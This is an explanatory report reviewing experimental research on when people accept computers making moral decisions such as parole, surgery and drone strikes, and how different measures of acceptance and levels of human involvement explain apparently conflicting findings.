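# When people accept machines as moral decision makers, and what that means for human oversight

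## What counts as accepting a machine's decision?

When a parole board in the United States considers releasing a prisoner, it may see a computer program's estimate of how likely that person is to commit another crime, but the board still decides. Similar programs help judges set bail and doctors read scans, and as these programs improve, somebody has to settle how much of the deciding to hand over to them. Public attitudes often come up in that debate, so psychologists, economists and political scientists have tried to measure them. Their results seem contradictory, because people firmly reject machine decisions in some experiments and rely on a machine's advice more than a human expert's in others. Some of this disagreement is real, but a good part of it arises because researchers have measured different things and called them all acceptance.

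In this report, a moral decision is one that seriously affects other people's life, liberty, health or fair treatment, such as whether to grant parole. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) separate "implicit" moral machines, whose mistakes can hurt people (a program that misses a skin cancer), from "explicit" ones, which have to trade one person's interests against another's (a program that matches kidney donors with patients). The definition covers both kinds, so a machine can make a moral decision without weighing moral values.

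The research goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert judges a case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts. The formulas did better, and the experts who heard about it were sceptical. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes how anecdotes about such scepticism became received wisdom decades before anyone tested them. The term "algorithm aversion" took hold in 2015, when Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used it for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. It now also covers preferring a human's decision or advice when the machine is at least as good, and judging the same decision more harshly because a machine made it. Logg and colleagues coined "algorithm appreciation" in 2019 to mean preferring a decision or advice, or giving it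 more weight, because it comes from a machine.

### Five ways to measure acceptance

The obvious way to find out whether people accept machines in parole decisions is to ask them. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) did this with 241 Americans and Canadians. Some read about CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions. The others read about a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. Everyone then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was appropriate for this decider to make parole decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that the law or somebody else should forbid it (reverse-scored). The average of these answers is a permissibility rating, which was 1.80 for CompNet and 3.42 for the committee.

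A permissibility rating measures how strongly people feel, but respondents give up nothing by choosing a low score. The scale also has no natural zero. The committee of human experts scored 3.42, not far above the midpoint, so participants didn't strongly endorse the experts either. The informative figure is the gap between the committee's rating and CompNet's. Participants learned nothing about how well CompNet predicts reoffending, so part of that gap may reflect a guess that it would do the job badly.

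Researchers can also name several deciders and let people pick one. Bigman and Gray did this with a medical case in which a child faces permanent paralysis after a car accident, and an operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him. Of 100 participants, 4 wanted a computer system to decide, 32 wanted the doctor to decide, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation. Choosing forces people to rank the options, and it resembles what a legislature or a hospital has to do. But the result depends heavily on which options are offered, and it can be summarized in different ways. A report could correctly say that 96% wanted a human to have the final say, or that 68% wanted the computer involved. If the only options had been the computer and the doctor, the 64 would have had to choose between them, and we don't know how they would have split.

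The third measure starts from people's own predictions. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, recruited 1,019 people with experience in policing or the law, among them paralegals, lawyers and a few judges. Participants read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and estimated how likely each one was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw somebody else's estimate and could revise their own. The advice came, according to a label that the researchers assigned at random, from a survey of people like the participant, from an experienced judge, or from an algorithm. The number was the same whatever the label. What the researchers wanted was the weight of advice:

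$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Say a paralegal first puts a defendant's risk at 40%. The algorithm's figure is 70%, and she revises hers to 52%. Her weight of advice is (52 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 12/30 = 0.4, meaning that she moved four tenths of the way. A score of 0 means that she ignored the advice and 1 that she adopted it outright. Had she started at 60% and ended at 64%, her score would again be 0.4, although her forecast barely moved; the division is there to correct for how much room she had. The formula has some awkward corners. It gives no answer when the first estimate already equals the advice, and a person who moves away from the advice gets a negative score, which Logg and colleagues reset to 0. (Kennedy and colleagues use absolute values, which hides the direction of the move.)

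People discount nearly all advice, so a low weight alone does not show aversion. Logg and colleagues note that someone who hears from a single randomly chosen adviser should generally average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, but people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice. Testing for aversion therefore requires comparing advisers. In the Kennedy experiment, 79% of participants gave the advice less than half weight, whoever it came from. The judge's advice got about 12% more weight than the survey's, and the algorithm's got a modest 6% or so more than the judge's. When Kennedy and colleagues instead measured how far the final forecast lay from the advice, the algorithm's lead over the judge was about one point and not statistically significant.

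A parole authority choosing a system might care less about whether people like algorithms than about which features make one tolerable. It could learn this from a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between or judge options whose features vary at random. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, 1,213 US adults each judged five proposals for using an algorithm in government, with nine attributes varying. Because the attributes varied at random, the effect of involving a human, for instance, is the difference in average acceptability between proposals that did and did not include one, averaged over everything else that varied. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, gave notice, allowed a hearing and involved a human. In *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, a conjoint experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), several features that worry researchers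 mattered little to respondents. If every proposal contains an algorithm, as in the survey of 1,213 adults, researchers can use the results to rank the terms of its use but not to estimate how many people would rather have no algorithm at all.

In all four of these measures, the participant's decision affects no one else. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), by contrast, 149 participants at a German university solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine a third person's pay. For some the agent was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm that the experimenters had programmed to be exactly as accurate as the people in the room. Everyone saw a chart of the agent's error record before choosing. Of those offered a human agent, 46.1% delegated, compared with 56.2% of those offered the algorithm, a difference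 that could easily be chance (p = 0.28).

An earlier experiment, *Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018), had found the opposite. People were reluctant to delegate to a machine a task that affected a third party. That study used a mathematical task, while Feier and colleagues used visual patterns so that participants would believe the machine could fail. This difference does not explain the disagreement, because it should, if anything, have made people less willing to use the machine.

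Delegation with money at stake is the hardest of the five measures to fake. It is also the furthest from parole, since the harm is a smaller payment for a laboratory session, which falls well short of a moral decision as defined above. People can also delegate for reasons that have little to do with trust. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman studied whether people use ChatGPT to offload responsibility. Participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could involve ChatGPT in the split if they spent some extra time. Someone who delegates to offload responsibility has not necessarily accepted the machine as a good judge.

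### Averse on one measure, appreciative on another

A lawyer who took part in several of these studies might give a parole computer a permissibility rating of 2. Offered a choice, she might pick a human board that sees the computer's estimate. When forecasting reoffending herself, she might move further towards an algorithm's figure than towards a judge's. These responses could be consistent. She may think that the program predicts well, but that deciding whether to release someone also involves questions of remorse or of what the victim is owed.

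Some people's stated opinions of algorithms conflict with how they use them. One of the professionals in the Kennedy experiment wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing every forecast to match the algorithm's. Another wrote that algorithms are good but gave this one's forecasts no weight. The same split appears between studies. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) also used risk assessments, and found the difference its title describes even though the assessments were equally accurate and equally biased under either label. It seems a mistake to ask which of these is the true attitude, because they help predict different things. Weight of advice is the better guide to what a parole board will do with a risk score, while ratings of fairness and permissibility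 are the better guide to whether the public would regard a machine as a legitimate replacement for the board.

Each measure is also ambiguous, because a single low rating does not show why a person turned a machine down. She may believe it is worse at the job, or she may dislike choosing a machine even when it is just as good. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, examined this distinction by varying what participants knew about whether a human or an algorithm had answered a set of economic questions. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers when evaluating them. The distinction matters in practice because evidence of accuracy can correct a mistaken belief but may not change a dislike.

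Results also depend on whether people compare two deciders side by side (joint evaluation) or judge one without seeing the other (separate evaluation). Bigman and Gray tested both with the child's operation. In joint evaluation, 7% of participants chose the computer when it and the doctor each had a 75% success rate. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer. In separate evaluation, each participant rated one decider, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. The computer's average rating was 2.49 and the doctor's was 2.94, and the success rate made no detectable difference to either.

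The usual explanation is that a figure like 95% means little without a comparison. That explanation fits imperfectly, because everyone in the separate version had read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average and did not act on the comparison. Bigman and Gray also changed the question along with the format. Participants who saw the options side by side chose between them, while the others rated permissibility, so the change of question may explain some of the difference. Joint evaluation also does not always change the verdict. Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithmic advice in both formats when guessing a stranger's weight. Outside the laboratory, an official comparing two parole systems evaluates them jointly, while a prisoner who has just been refused parole by one of them mostly evaluates that system on its own.

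### Whether, how, and on whose advice

People who discuss public acceptance of AI often conflate three questions. For parole, these are whether a machine should decide, how it should weigh the risk to the public against the prisoner's efforts at rehabilitation if it does decide, and whether a person making the decision would like to see the machine's estimate first. Permissibility ratings address whether a machine should decide, and weight of advice addresses whether its advice is welcome.

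The most famous study in the area, the Moral Machine, was an online experiment about how a self-driving car should decide. Visitors saw a car that could no longer avoid a collision and chose which group of road users it should spare. The scenarios varied nine possible priorities, such as the number of people in each group and their ages, which produced millions of combinations. Bonnefon and colleagues explain that the experiment could cover that many only because it went viral and drew millions of participants. The result was a large set of preferences about the rule the car should follow. Visitors who thought that no program should ever make such a choice could not express this by choosing whom to spare, and their answers went into the data with everyone else's. Bigman and Gray make the same point about the wider literature on moral machines, where researchers had mostly asked what rules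 machines should follow and had skipped the question of whether machines should be deciding.

Answers about how a machine should decide also depend on how the question is worded. Participants in the Moral Machine said what the car should do. Other researchers have asked what people would want as passengers, as pedestrians, or without knowing which they would be, and the answers can differ. An early study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people wanted self-driving cars to save the greatest number, unless they were in the car themselves. Instead of asking people what they prefer, some researchers have them make the car's decisions in a virtual environment and infer their priorities from what they do.

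### Degrees of human involvement

Whether a machine should decide is not a yes-or-no matter either, because a person can keep a larger or smaller part in the decision. For parole the main arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | What happens in a parole case |
|---|---|
| Human only | The board decides without any machine estimate. |
| Machine advice (human in the loop) | The board sees a risk estimate, gives it whatever weight it likes, and decides. |
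| Human approval (human in the loop) | The machine recommends release or refusal, and nothing happens until the board approves. |
| Monitoring (human on the loop) | The machine's decisions take effect, while an official watches and can step in. |
| Full automation | The machine decides and nobody reviews individual cases. |

The boundaries between levels of automation are less firm than a table suggests. If a board approves every recommendation without opening the file, the process is close to fully automated, even though it formally has a human in the loop.

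Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from comparing different rows. Bigman and Gray's participants rated CompNet as the maker of parole decisions, and the description mentioned no human who could overrule it. Participants in the Kennedy experiment controlled their own forecasts and could disregard the algorithm without penalty. A low rating for CompNet is therefore compatible with a high weight of advice in the Kennedy experiment. The surgery vote, in which 4 people chose the computer alone and 64 chose the advised doctor, shows how much responses can differ between full automation and machine advice within a single sample.

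The evidence is also spread unevenly across the rows. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments in which people decide with the help of AI, a literature that had grown quickly over the preceding five years. It deliberately excludes research on full automation. In the studies it covers, a person typically receives a prediction or recommendation and may follow or ignore it. The most common legal task was predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts also mostly use algorithms to help a human decide. Kennedy and colleagues cite a count of 11 US states, and 178 counties in other states, that use algorithms to assess criminal risk.

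## Do people object to machines deciding moral questions?

Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experimental studies of how people deal with machines and concluded that people readily accept a machine's help but dislike handing the whole decision over to it. For moral decisions, much of the evidence for that dislike comes from Bigman and Gray's nine studies, which produced the CompNet parole ratings. They ran the studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, mostly with about 240 people from the United States and Canada in each. In a typical study, each participant read about one decision maker, either human or machine, and filled in the permissibility scale.

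### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

In the first study, participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new car model either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them. The program's average rating was 2.80 out of 5 and the driver's was 4.33. The second was the parole study with CompNet and the committee. Its text may have tilted the answers slightly against CompNet, because everyone read that the convict's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony matter to the decision, and few people would expect a computer to understand either.

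Unlike in these two studies, participants in the next four learned how the decision turned out. Bigman and Gray's surgery case was the injured child whom an operation might cure or kill. Nobody could reach his parents, and either a computer system called HealthComp or a Dr Jones chose to operate. The child died. In the drone case, either a computer system called CompNet or a Colonel Jones fired a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb of Baghdad. The missile missed him and killed four children on their way to school.

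Both descriptions were obviously flawed because they called the machine "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and credited the doctor and the colonel with plenty of it. This more or less gave participants a reason to object to the machine. When Bigman and Gray reran the drone study without those phrases, the gap between the two ratings shrank only from 1.28 to 1.12. Participants clearly objected even without the wording, though it may have added a little to their objection.

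The fifth and sixth studies added good outcomes. Some participants read that the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few bystanders. In the new surgery version, which also left out compassion, the operation succeeded and the child regained control of his body. The table gives the average ratings from these studies and from part of the ninth study, discussed below.

| Decision | People recruited | Machine | Human | Gap |
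|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, no outcome given | 242 | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 241 | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| Surgery, child dies | 240 | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 242 | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |
| The same strike, compassion not mentioned | 243 | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.12 |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes averaged | 485 | 1.90 | 3.53 | 1.63 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 239 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |
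| Surgery, success rates given | 482 | 2.49 | 2.94 | 0.45 |

Participants rated the machine lower than the human every time. In the study with both drone outcomes, the average rating was 0.71 points higher when the strike killed a terrorist than when it killed four children, and 1.63 points higher when a human made the decision than when a machine did. The decision maker apparently mattered more than twice as much to participants as the outcome.

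Bigman and Gray take the good-outcome results to mean that people are not objecting merely because they expect machines to decide worse. The results don't settle this, because the questions ask whether the decider should be making "these decisions", in the plural, and one successful operation is weak evidence about the next. A participant could be glad that the child recovered and still believe that HealthComp gets such cases wrong more often than doctors do. Participants would need to know the success rates to rule that out, and they were given those only in the ninth study.

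### Does a moral decider need a mind?

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people want moral decision makers to have a full human mind. Researchers who study mind perception measure how much agency (the capacity to think and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel) people attribute to something. Participants in the second to sixth studies rated their decision maker on both, from 1 to 5. In the parole study, CompNet scored 2.73 for agency against the committee's 3.88, and 1.20 for experience against 3.70. Participants saw the computer as having a limited ability to think and almost no ability to feel, although nobody in that study had told them this.

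To test the explanation, Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis, which splits the difference between two groups into parts that run through other measured variables and a remainder. The drone study without the compassion wording is the cleanest example. CompNet's permissibility rating was 1.12 points below the colonel's, and its agency rating was 1.14 points below his. Among people who had read about the same decider and gave it similar experience ratings, each extra point of agency went with roughly 0.37 points of permissibility. Multiplying 1.14 by 0.37 gives 0.42, the part of the gap that runs through agency. The experience ratings were 1.97 points apart, and the same calculation for them gives 0.54:

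$$1.12 = 0.42\ \text{(agency)} + 0.54\ \text{(experience)} + 0.16\ \text{(remainder)}$$

The published coefficients are half this size because the analysis codes the human as −1 and the machine as 1, two units apart. The part of the gap that perceived mind doesn't explain is small enough here to be chance. In the parole study and the study with two drone outcomes, it was too large to attribute to chance. In the successful surgery, agency accounted for a detectable part of the gap but experience did not, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people reject machines mainly because machines can't feel.

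A mediation analysis can show that the two sets of ratings move together as the explanation predicts, but it can't show that one causes the other, because the researchers randomly assigned only the decider, not participants' beliefs about its mind. In the surgery and drone studies, people also rated permissibility before mind, so saying that the law should stop a computer from ordering missile strikes may have made them less inclined to say it could think. Participants credited the decider with more mind when the strike succeeded (2.89) than when it failed (2.56), which hints that their other judgments affected their ratings of mind, though they may also have taken success as a sign of good planning.

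In the study with two drone outcomes, CompNet's average experience rating was 1.10, and nearly everyone gave it the lowest possible score. The estimated link between experience and permissibility therefore comes almost entirely from differences in how much people thought Colonel Jones feels, and it may not hold for machines.

A better test is to vary how much mind a decider appears to have, which Bigman and Gray did with a human and with a machine. In the human version, 485 people read about a Colonel Jones with high or low agency and high or low experience. His average permissibility rating was 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low, and 3.24 with high experience and 2.76 with low. So both capacities seem to matter for a human decider, by about half a point each.

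In the eighth study, the machine version, 240 participants read the surgery case and then listened to a recording of HealthComp. Some heard an expressionless computer voice that claimed no emotions, and the others heard an expressive voice that claimed to have them. The average permissibility ratings were 2.29 and 2.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

Part of the reason may be that the voice wasn't convincing. It raised HealthComp's experience rating from 1.14 to 1.95, but Dr Jones had scored about 4 in the earlier surgery studies, so most listeners still thought the machine felt very little. Bigman and Gray suggest instead that two effects cancelled out. In their mediation analysis, perceiving more mind in the machine went with higher permissibility, but the emotional voice lowered permissibility once the analysis accounted for this. They suspect the cause was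 the "uncanny valley", the unease people can feel about machines that seem almost human. This is a guess based on the same kind of analysis as before, which is weak evidence of cause and effect.

### Advice, override and success rates

In the seventh study, the surgery vote, most people wanted the doctor to decide with HealthComp's recommendation. Bigman and Gray read the 32% who wanted the doctor to decide alone as a sign of how hard the aversion is to overcome, since these people rejected even advice that the doctor could ignore. Some of them may have doubted the advice because they had no information about its quality. Most of the other participants seem to object to the machine having the final say.

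A different safeguard, telling people that humans could override the computers, had no significant effect in any of the three surveys in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018). The 296 Mechanical Turk participants used a seven-point scale, from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans", to say who should make the decisions in 18 scenarios, including the sentencing of convicted criminals. Some had read that humans could override the computers and others that they could not. The effect was still not significant after the researchers added reminders before each question.

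The two results conflict less than they appear to. A doctor with a computer adviser still makes the decision, whereas a computer with a human override decides unless somebody steps in. Participants in the Kramer surveys also saw only one of the two arrangements, while people in the surgery vote saw all the options side by side.

The ninth study supplied the missing success rates. When participants saw the two deciders side by side and the computer was as successful as the doctor, 93% still chose the doctor. This is the best evidence in the set that people object to something other than inaccuracy. But with equal success rates, even a slight preference is enough to determine the choice. Most people chose the computer when its success rate was 20 points higher, which suggests that few of them regarded a machine's decision as forbidden outright, although about 28% still chose the doctor.

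Among participants who rated only one decider, the success rate had no detectable effect on ratings. They rated the expert HealthComp slightly lower (2.63) than the average doctor (2.94), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). However, the overall gap between machine and human was the smallest in the table. These participants had read that the decider had been making such decisions at the hospital for three years, and this track record may have made the machine more acceptable. That evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from comparing separate studies.

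### Familiar machines and ordinary decisions

In the Kramer surveys, participants leaned towards computers for some decisions, such as how closely a car should follow the one in front and which advertisements people should see. Kramer and colleagues noticed that people might already have heard of computers making these decisions. In the second survey, participants who knew more about computers making a particular decision were more willing to have computers make it in 16 of the 18 scenarios. In the third survey, this held in only 7. Still, the only consistent predictors of preferences were familiarity and how good people thought computers and humans were at complicated tasks in general. Age, empathy and appetite for risk didn't predict preferences.

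People who like computers may also read more about them, so the researchers tried to create some familiarity by experiment. They used kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are a poor match swap donors. Participants knew little about these exchanges and had no strong view on who should run them, and computers already ran some. In two experiments with a total of 177 people, each participant read one version of a short article and gave their preferences before and after. Every version said that either computers or humans could direct an exchange. Some added that computers already did so in places, some that computers were believed to achieve higher success rates, and some both.

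Preferences moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. The article with no evidence also moved people, and adding one piece of evidence worked no better than adding none. Kramer and colleagues suspected that readers who got one fact noticed that the other was missing. In a follow-up with 154 people, those who imagined learning that computers already coordinated exchanges moved 0.78 points towards computers. When the text added that there was not yet enough data to say whether computers did it better, they moved 0.29 points towards humans. The first two experiments had no control group that answered twice without reading an article in between, so some of the half-point shift could come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see. But the follow-up does suggest that people want to know how well a machine performs, and that they can take its current use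 as a sign that it performs well.

The nine studies include no non-moral decision for comparison. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that the same aversion might occur outside morality, and Chugunova and Sele point out that it does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found it when people were forecasting such things as airline passenger numbers. Without a matched non-moral case, the studies cannot show how much of the 1.62-point gap for parole is due to morality and how much is due to computers taking over a job that people are used to seeing humans do.

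### When the decision has real consequences

The evidence so far concerns imaginary cases, but money was at stake in Gogoll and Uhl's laboratory experiment. According to Chugunova and Sele, the 264 student participants preferred to hand the task to a human and punished others who had chosen the algorithm.

Gogoll and Uhl also measured how useful people thought the machine was and how much they trusted it. They measured trust with a game in which people can gain or lose money by trusting another player. Neither factor explained the reluctance, nor did the other explanations they tested in a survey afterwards. They concluded that people may be averse to machines in moral matters as such. They reached this conclusion by elimination, so it depends on how complete their list of alternatives was and how well a short experiment can measure each one.

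Later experiments with money have found little evidence that people object to machines making moral decisions. As the previous section described, Feier and colleagues found no significant reluctance to delegate to an algorithm. The people affected by the delegation were, if anything, kinder when a machine was involved. After a bad result, they could raise or cut the responsible person's pay. On average, they added 12.96 units of experimental money if a machine had failed on that person's behalf and 8.53 if the person had failed without help. With a human delegate, the two figures were nearly the same, at 8.26 and 7.29. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) used a modified dictator game, in which deciders divide money with someone who has no say. Either two people decided jointly, or one person and a machine did. Working with a machine had no detectable effect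 on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on their choices.

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that people object to machines deciding moral questions. It reports two experiments with 5,639 participants, who chose between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, participants could pass the decision to a delegate, randomly assigned to be either another participant or "an AI", with no further details about the AI. In a mostly student sample, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In larger samples that matched the German and US populations on age and gender, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

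In the larger samples, participants who faced a purely hypothetical version also delegated more often to the AI (25.9%) than to a person (20.7%). Real consequences widened the difference to 29.7% against 15.9%. The choice of human probably does more to explain why the aversion to HealthComp did not appear here. HealthComp was compared with a doctor, while this AI was compared with a stranger who had no special knowledge of charities. Among the students who delegated to the AI, 44% explained that it would make a better decision, a reason that fewer than 4% of those who delegated to a person gave. Most people in every group kept the decision for themselves, so the results show that people may prefer an AI to a stranger as a delegate, but not that they want AI to decide.

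The experiment does help with two other doubts about the nine studies. The first is that CompNet and HealthComp were fictional computers that participants met in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot. Hüholt and Szech list later studies that again found aversion, in medical AI, consumer services and high-stakes dilemmas, so the result doesn't depend on those two fictional computers. The second is about the samples, because Bigman and Gray wondered whether people elsewhere, for example in Japan, might be more accepting. Hüholt and Szech found no detectable difference between Germans and Americans in how much they favoured the AI delegate, although both countries are rich and Western.

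A participant's own position in the case may matter more than nationality. Readers of the surgery and parole cases were bystanders, and Bigman and Gray say the aversion could be weaker or stronger in people with something at stake. Hüholt and Szech describe an experiment by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) on fictional layoffs. People deciding on their own behalf were more eager to hand the choice to an AI than people deciding for somebody else, and in interviews they mostly said they wanted to be rid of the responsibility. The people who stood to lose their jobs preferred a human, at least when the decider was acting on his or her own behalf.

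## Why do people object?

Bigman and Gray's explanation, that people want moral decision makers to have a mind, doesn't explain everything. Perceived mind accounted for only part of the gap in the parole study, and giving HealthComp an expressive voice didn't detectably help. Researchers have proposed other reasons that could replace or add to this one, and each would call for a different remedy. A hospital could change how its program weighs one patient against another, or name a doctor who answers for the result, but neither would help much if patients object because the program has no feelings.

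### Machines that only count consequences

People may object because they think a moral decision should involve more than picking whichever option scores best on some measured outcome, which is what they expect a machine to do. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) call this strategy maximization in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*. They found that consumers think algorithms are more likely than humans to maximize, and object to this when a decision involves a moral tradeoff. The same people may be happy for a program to choose their route to work. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, contrasts navigation, which has few moral implications, with deciding which patients to treat first.

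Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, examined the idea in four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first study, 1,008 participants read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar. An adviser either recommended the killing for the greater good or rejected it because killing people is just wrong. Recommending it is utilitarian, which means judging an act only by its consequences for everyone. Some participants read that their advisers were human experts and others that they were AI, but the human and AI advisers gave the same reasons. Participants trusted the AI advisers less and were less willing to rely on them for other issues. A second study with 1,030 people found the same, though average trust in the AI tended to be above the middle of the scale.

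Participants did expect AI to be utilitarian. In the second study, non-utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. In the last study, 377 people compared four unlabelled advisers on whether someone should kill a colleague to stop a bomb. One adviser always said yes and another always said no. A third changed from no to yes when the number of people saved rose from 5 to about 1,000, and a fourth did so when the killer was a woman instead of a man. The adviser that always said yes was picked as the most likely AI by 48.5% of participants, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. In an earlier study of 189 people, which didn't include an adviser that always said yes, participants thought the erratic adviser was most likely to be an AI. So people may also expect AI to be unreliable, though less strongly than they expect it to be utilitarian.

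This expectation doesn't seem to be the main reason for distrust. If it were, people should trust an AI that rejects the killing about as much as a human who rejects it, but they trusted the AI less. The AI's disadvantage was not detectably smaller for non-utilitarian advice in either of the two large studies. In the second study's killing dilemmas, it was larger after adjusting for how much participants agreed with the advice.

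The explanation could still hold if people treat one acceptable answer from an AI as a fluke, and Myers and Everett found signs that they do. Participants who agreed with a human adviser tended to expect to agree with that adviser again, but agreeing with an AI did not raise this expectation in the same way. If so, an AI would need a long record of non-utilitarian advice to change anyone's mind, and these studies did not give participants such a record.

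### Different rules for robots

People may also apply different moral rules to machines, accepting an act from a robot that they would condemn in a person, or the reverse. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* tested this with a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A train without brakes is about to crash and kill four miners. A repairman, a repair robot or an AI can save them by diverting the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Participants read what happened and used a slider to rate how much blame the decider deserved, from none to the most possible. The third experiment changed how the train could be stopped, but saving the four still meant killing one person.

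| Experiment | Decider | Blame for intervening | Blame for not intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with pictures | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First, with pictures | Mechanical-looking robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, text only | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Third, text only | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with a picture | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with a picture | Mechanical-looking robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

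Participants blamed the human much more for sacrificing the one miner than for letting the four die. They blamed the robot about equally for either choice, or slightly more for letting the four die. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people picture a mechanical robot as more rational and less affected by guilt, and so find it more acceptable for the robot to make the sacrifice.

The effect does not appear consistently. In the first experiment, it disappeared when the text described directing the train "toward the single miner", and a second experiment with 941 people did not find it. The third gave weak support, with p-values of 0.031 for the text-only version and 0.08 for the version with a picture. The 0.031 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. More encouragingly, *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that Japanese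 and American participants both blamed robots more for failing to intervene.

The dilemmas differ, which may explain why these results seem to clash with the distrust of utilitarian advice. Diverting a train kills someone as a side effect, whereas smothering the baby is the means of saving the others. In the first adviser study, 70.3% of participants favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect, and 42.3% when it was the means. People may well want a robot to sacrifice one person to save more in cases where they themselves approve of doing so.

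*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) reviews several other experiments, which show that the objection depends on what the machine chooses. People accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not a machine's. They accepted both human and robot nurses disobeying orders that would violate a patient's autonomy. In a sea rescue scenario, they condemned a robot for saving two drunk people who had caused the accident instead of one innocent victim, but did not criticize a human lifeguard for either choice.

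The review argues that a general aversion to machine decisions should affect all of them equally. This claim is too strong because the participants judged decisions that an agent had already made, and someone can approve of a robot nurse's refusal while thinking that robots shouldn't have such authority. The rescue case also weakens the idea that people apply separate rules to machines. People seemed to want the robot to save the larger number in the mine, but they condemned it for doing so at sea. Unless researchers can predict which rule applies where, "different norms" is mostly a description of the results rather than an explanation of them.

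*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) measured reactions to both the decider and the choice. Participants in China rated how permissible it was for an autonomous system or an experienced driver to decide in an unavoidable crash, once before learning the choice and once after. In the first experiment, with 254 people, the car could swerve and kill one pedestrian or continue and kill two. Participants rated both deciders higher when they swerved, and rated the human higher than the AI for either choice.

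In the second experiment, with 269 people, swerving would save two pedestrians but send the car over a cliff and kill its driver. Participants rated the AI and Mr Y out of 5 before and after learning the choice. When the AI stayed in its lane and saved the driver, its rating rose from 2.24 to 2.77. When Mr Y did the same and saved himself, his fell from 4.03 to 2.92, which almost closed the gap. Participants felt more anger, contempt and disgust towards the AI than towards Mr Y if the driver died, but less anger and contempt towards the AI if the driver lived.

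This isn't a fair test of whether people apply different rules to machines, because Mr Y sacrifices himself, while the AI sacrifices somebody else. A chauffeur who drove his passenger over the cliff would be a better match for the AI, and people might be just as angry with him. In the first experiment, where the decision maker's own life was not at stake, there was no detectable difference of this kind in any of the ten emotions.

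Different rules also can't explain the 1.73-point gap that existed before participants knew what either decider had done. Nor can they explain why people rejected CompNet as a parole authority, since those people hadn't read about any decision it had made.

### Nobody to blame

If a doctor's decision kills a patient, the family can sue the doctor, who may lose her licence. Nobody can sue HealthComp or take away its licence, so people may object to it because they fear that no one will be held responsible for its mistakes. They may also fear that humans will lose control of what the machine does.

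The most direct evidence comes from the mine experiments, in which Malle and Scheutz asked participants to explain their blame ratings. Between 23% and 35.5% refused to accept that a robot or an AI can be blamed. In their earlier studies too, people who refused had typically said that a robot lacks moral capacities or that its programmers were responsible. These people often set the slider to zero, which made machines look less blameworthy than other participants judged them to be. In the illustrated version of the third experiment, 45% refused to blame the AI, compared with 26% for the two robots. That AI was a stationary computer, so it is the closest match for CompNet and HealthComp.

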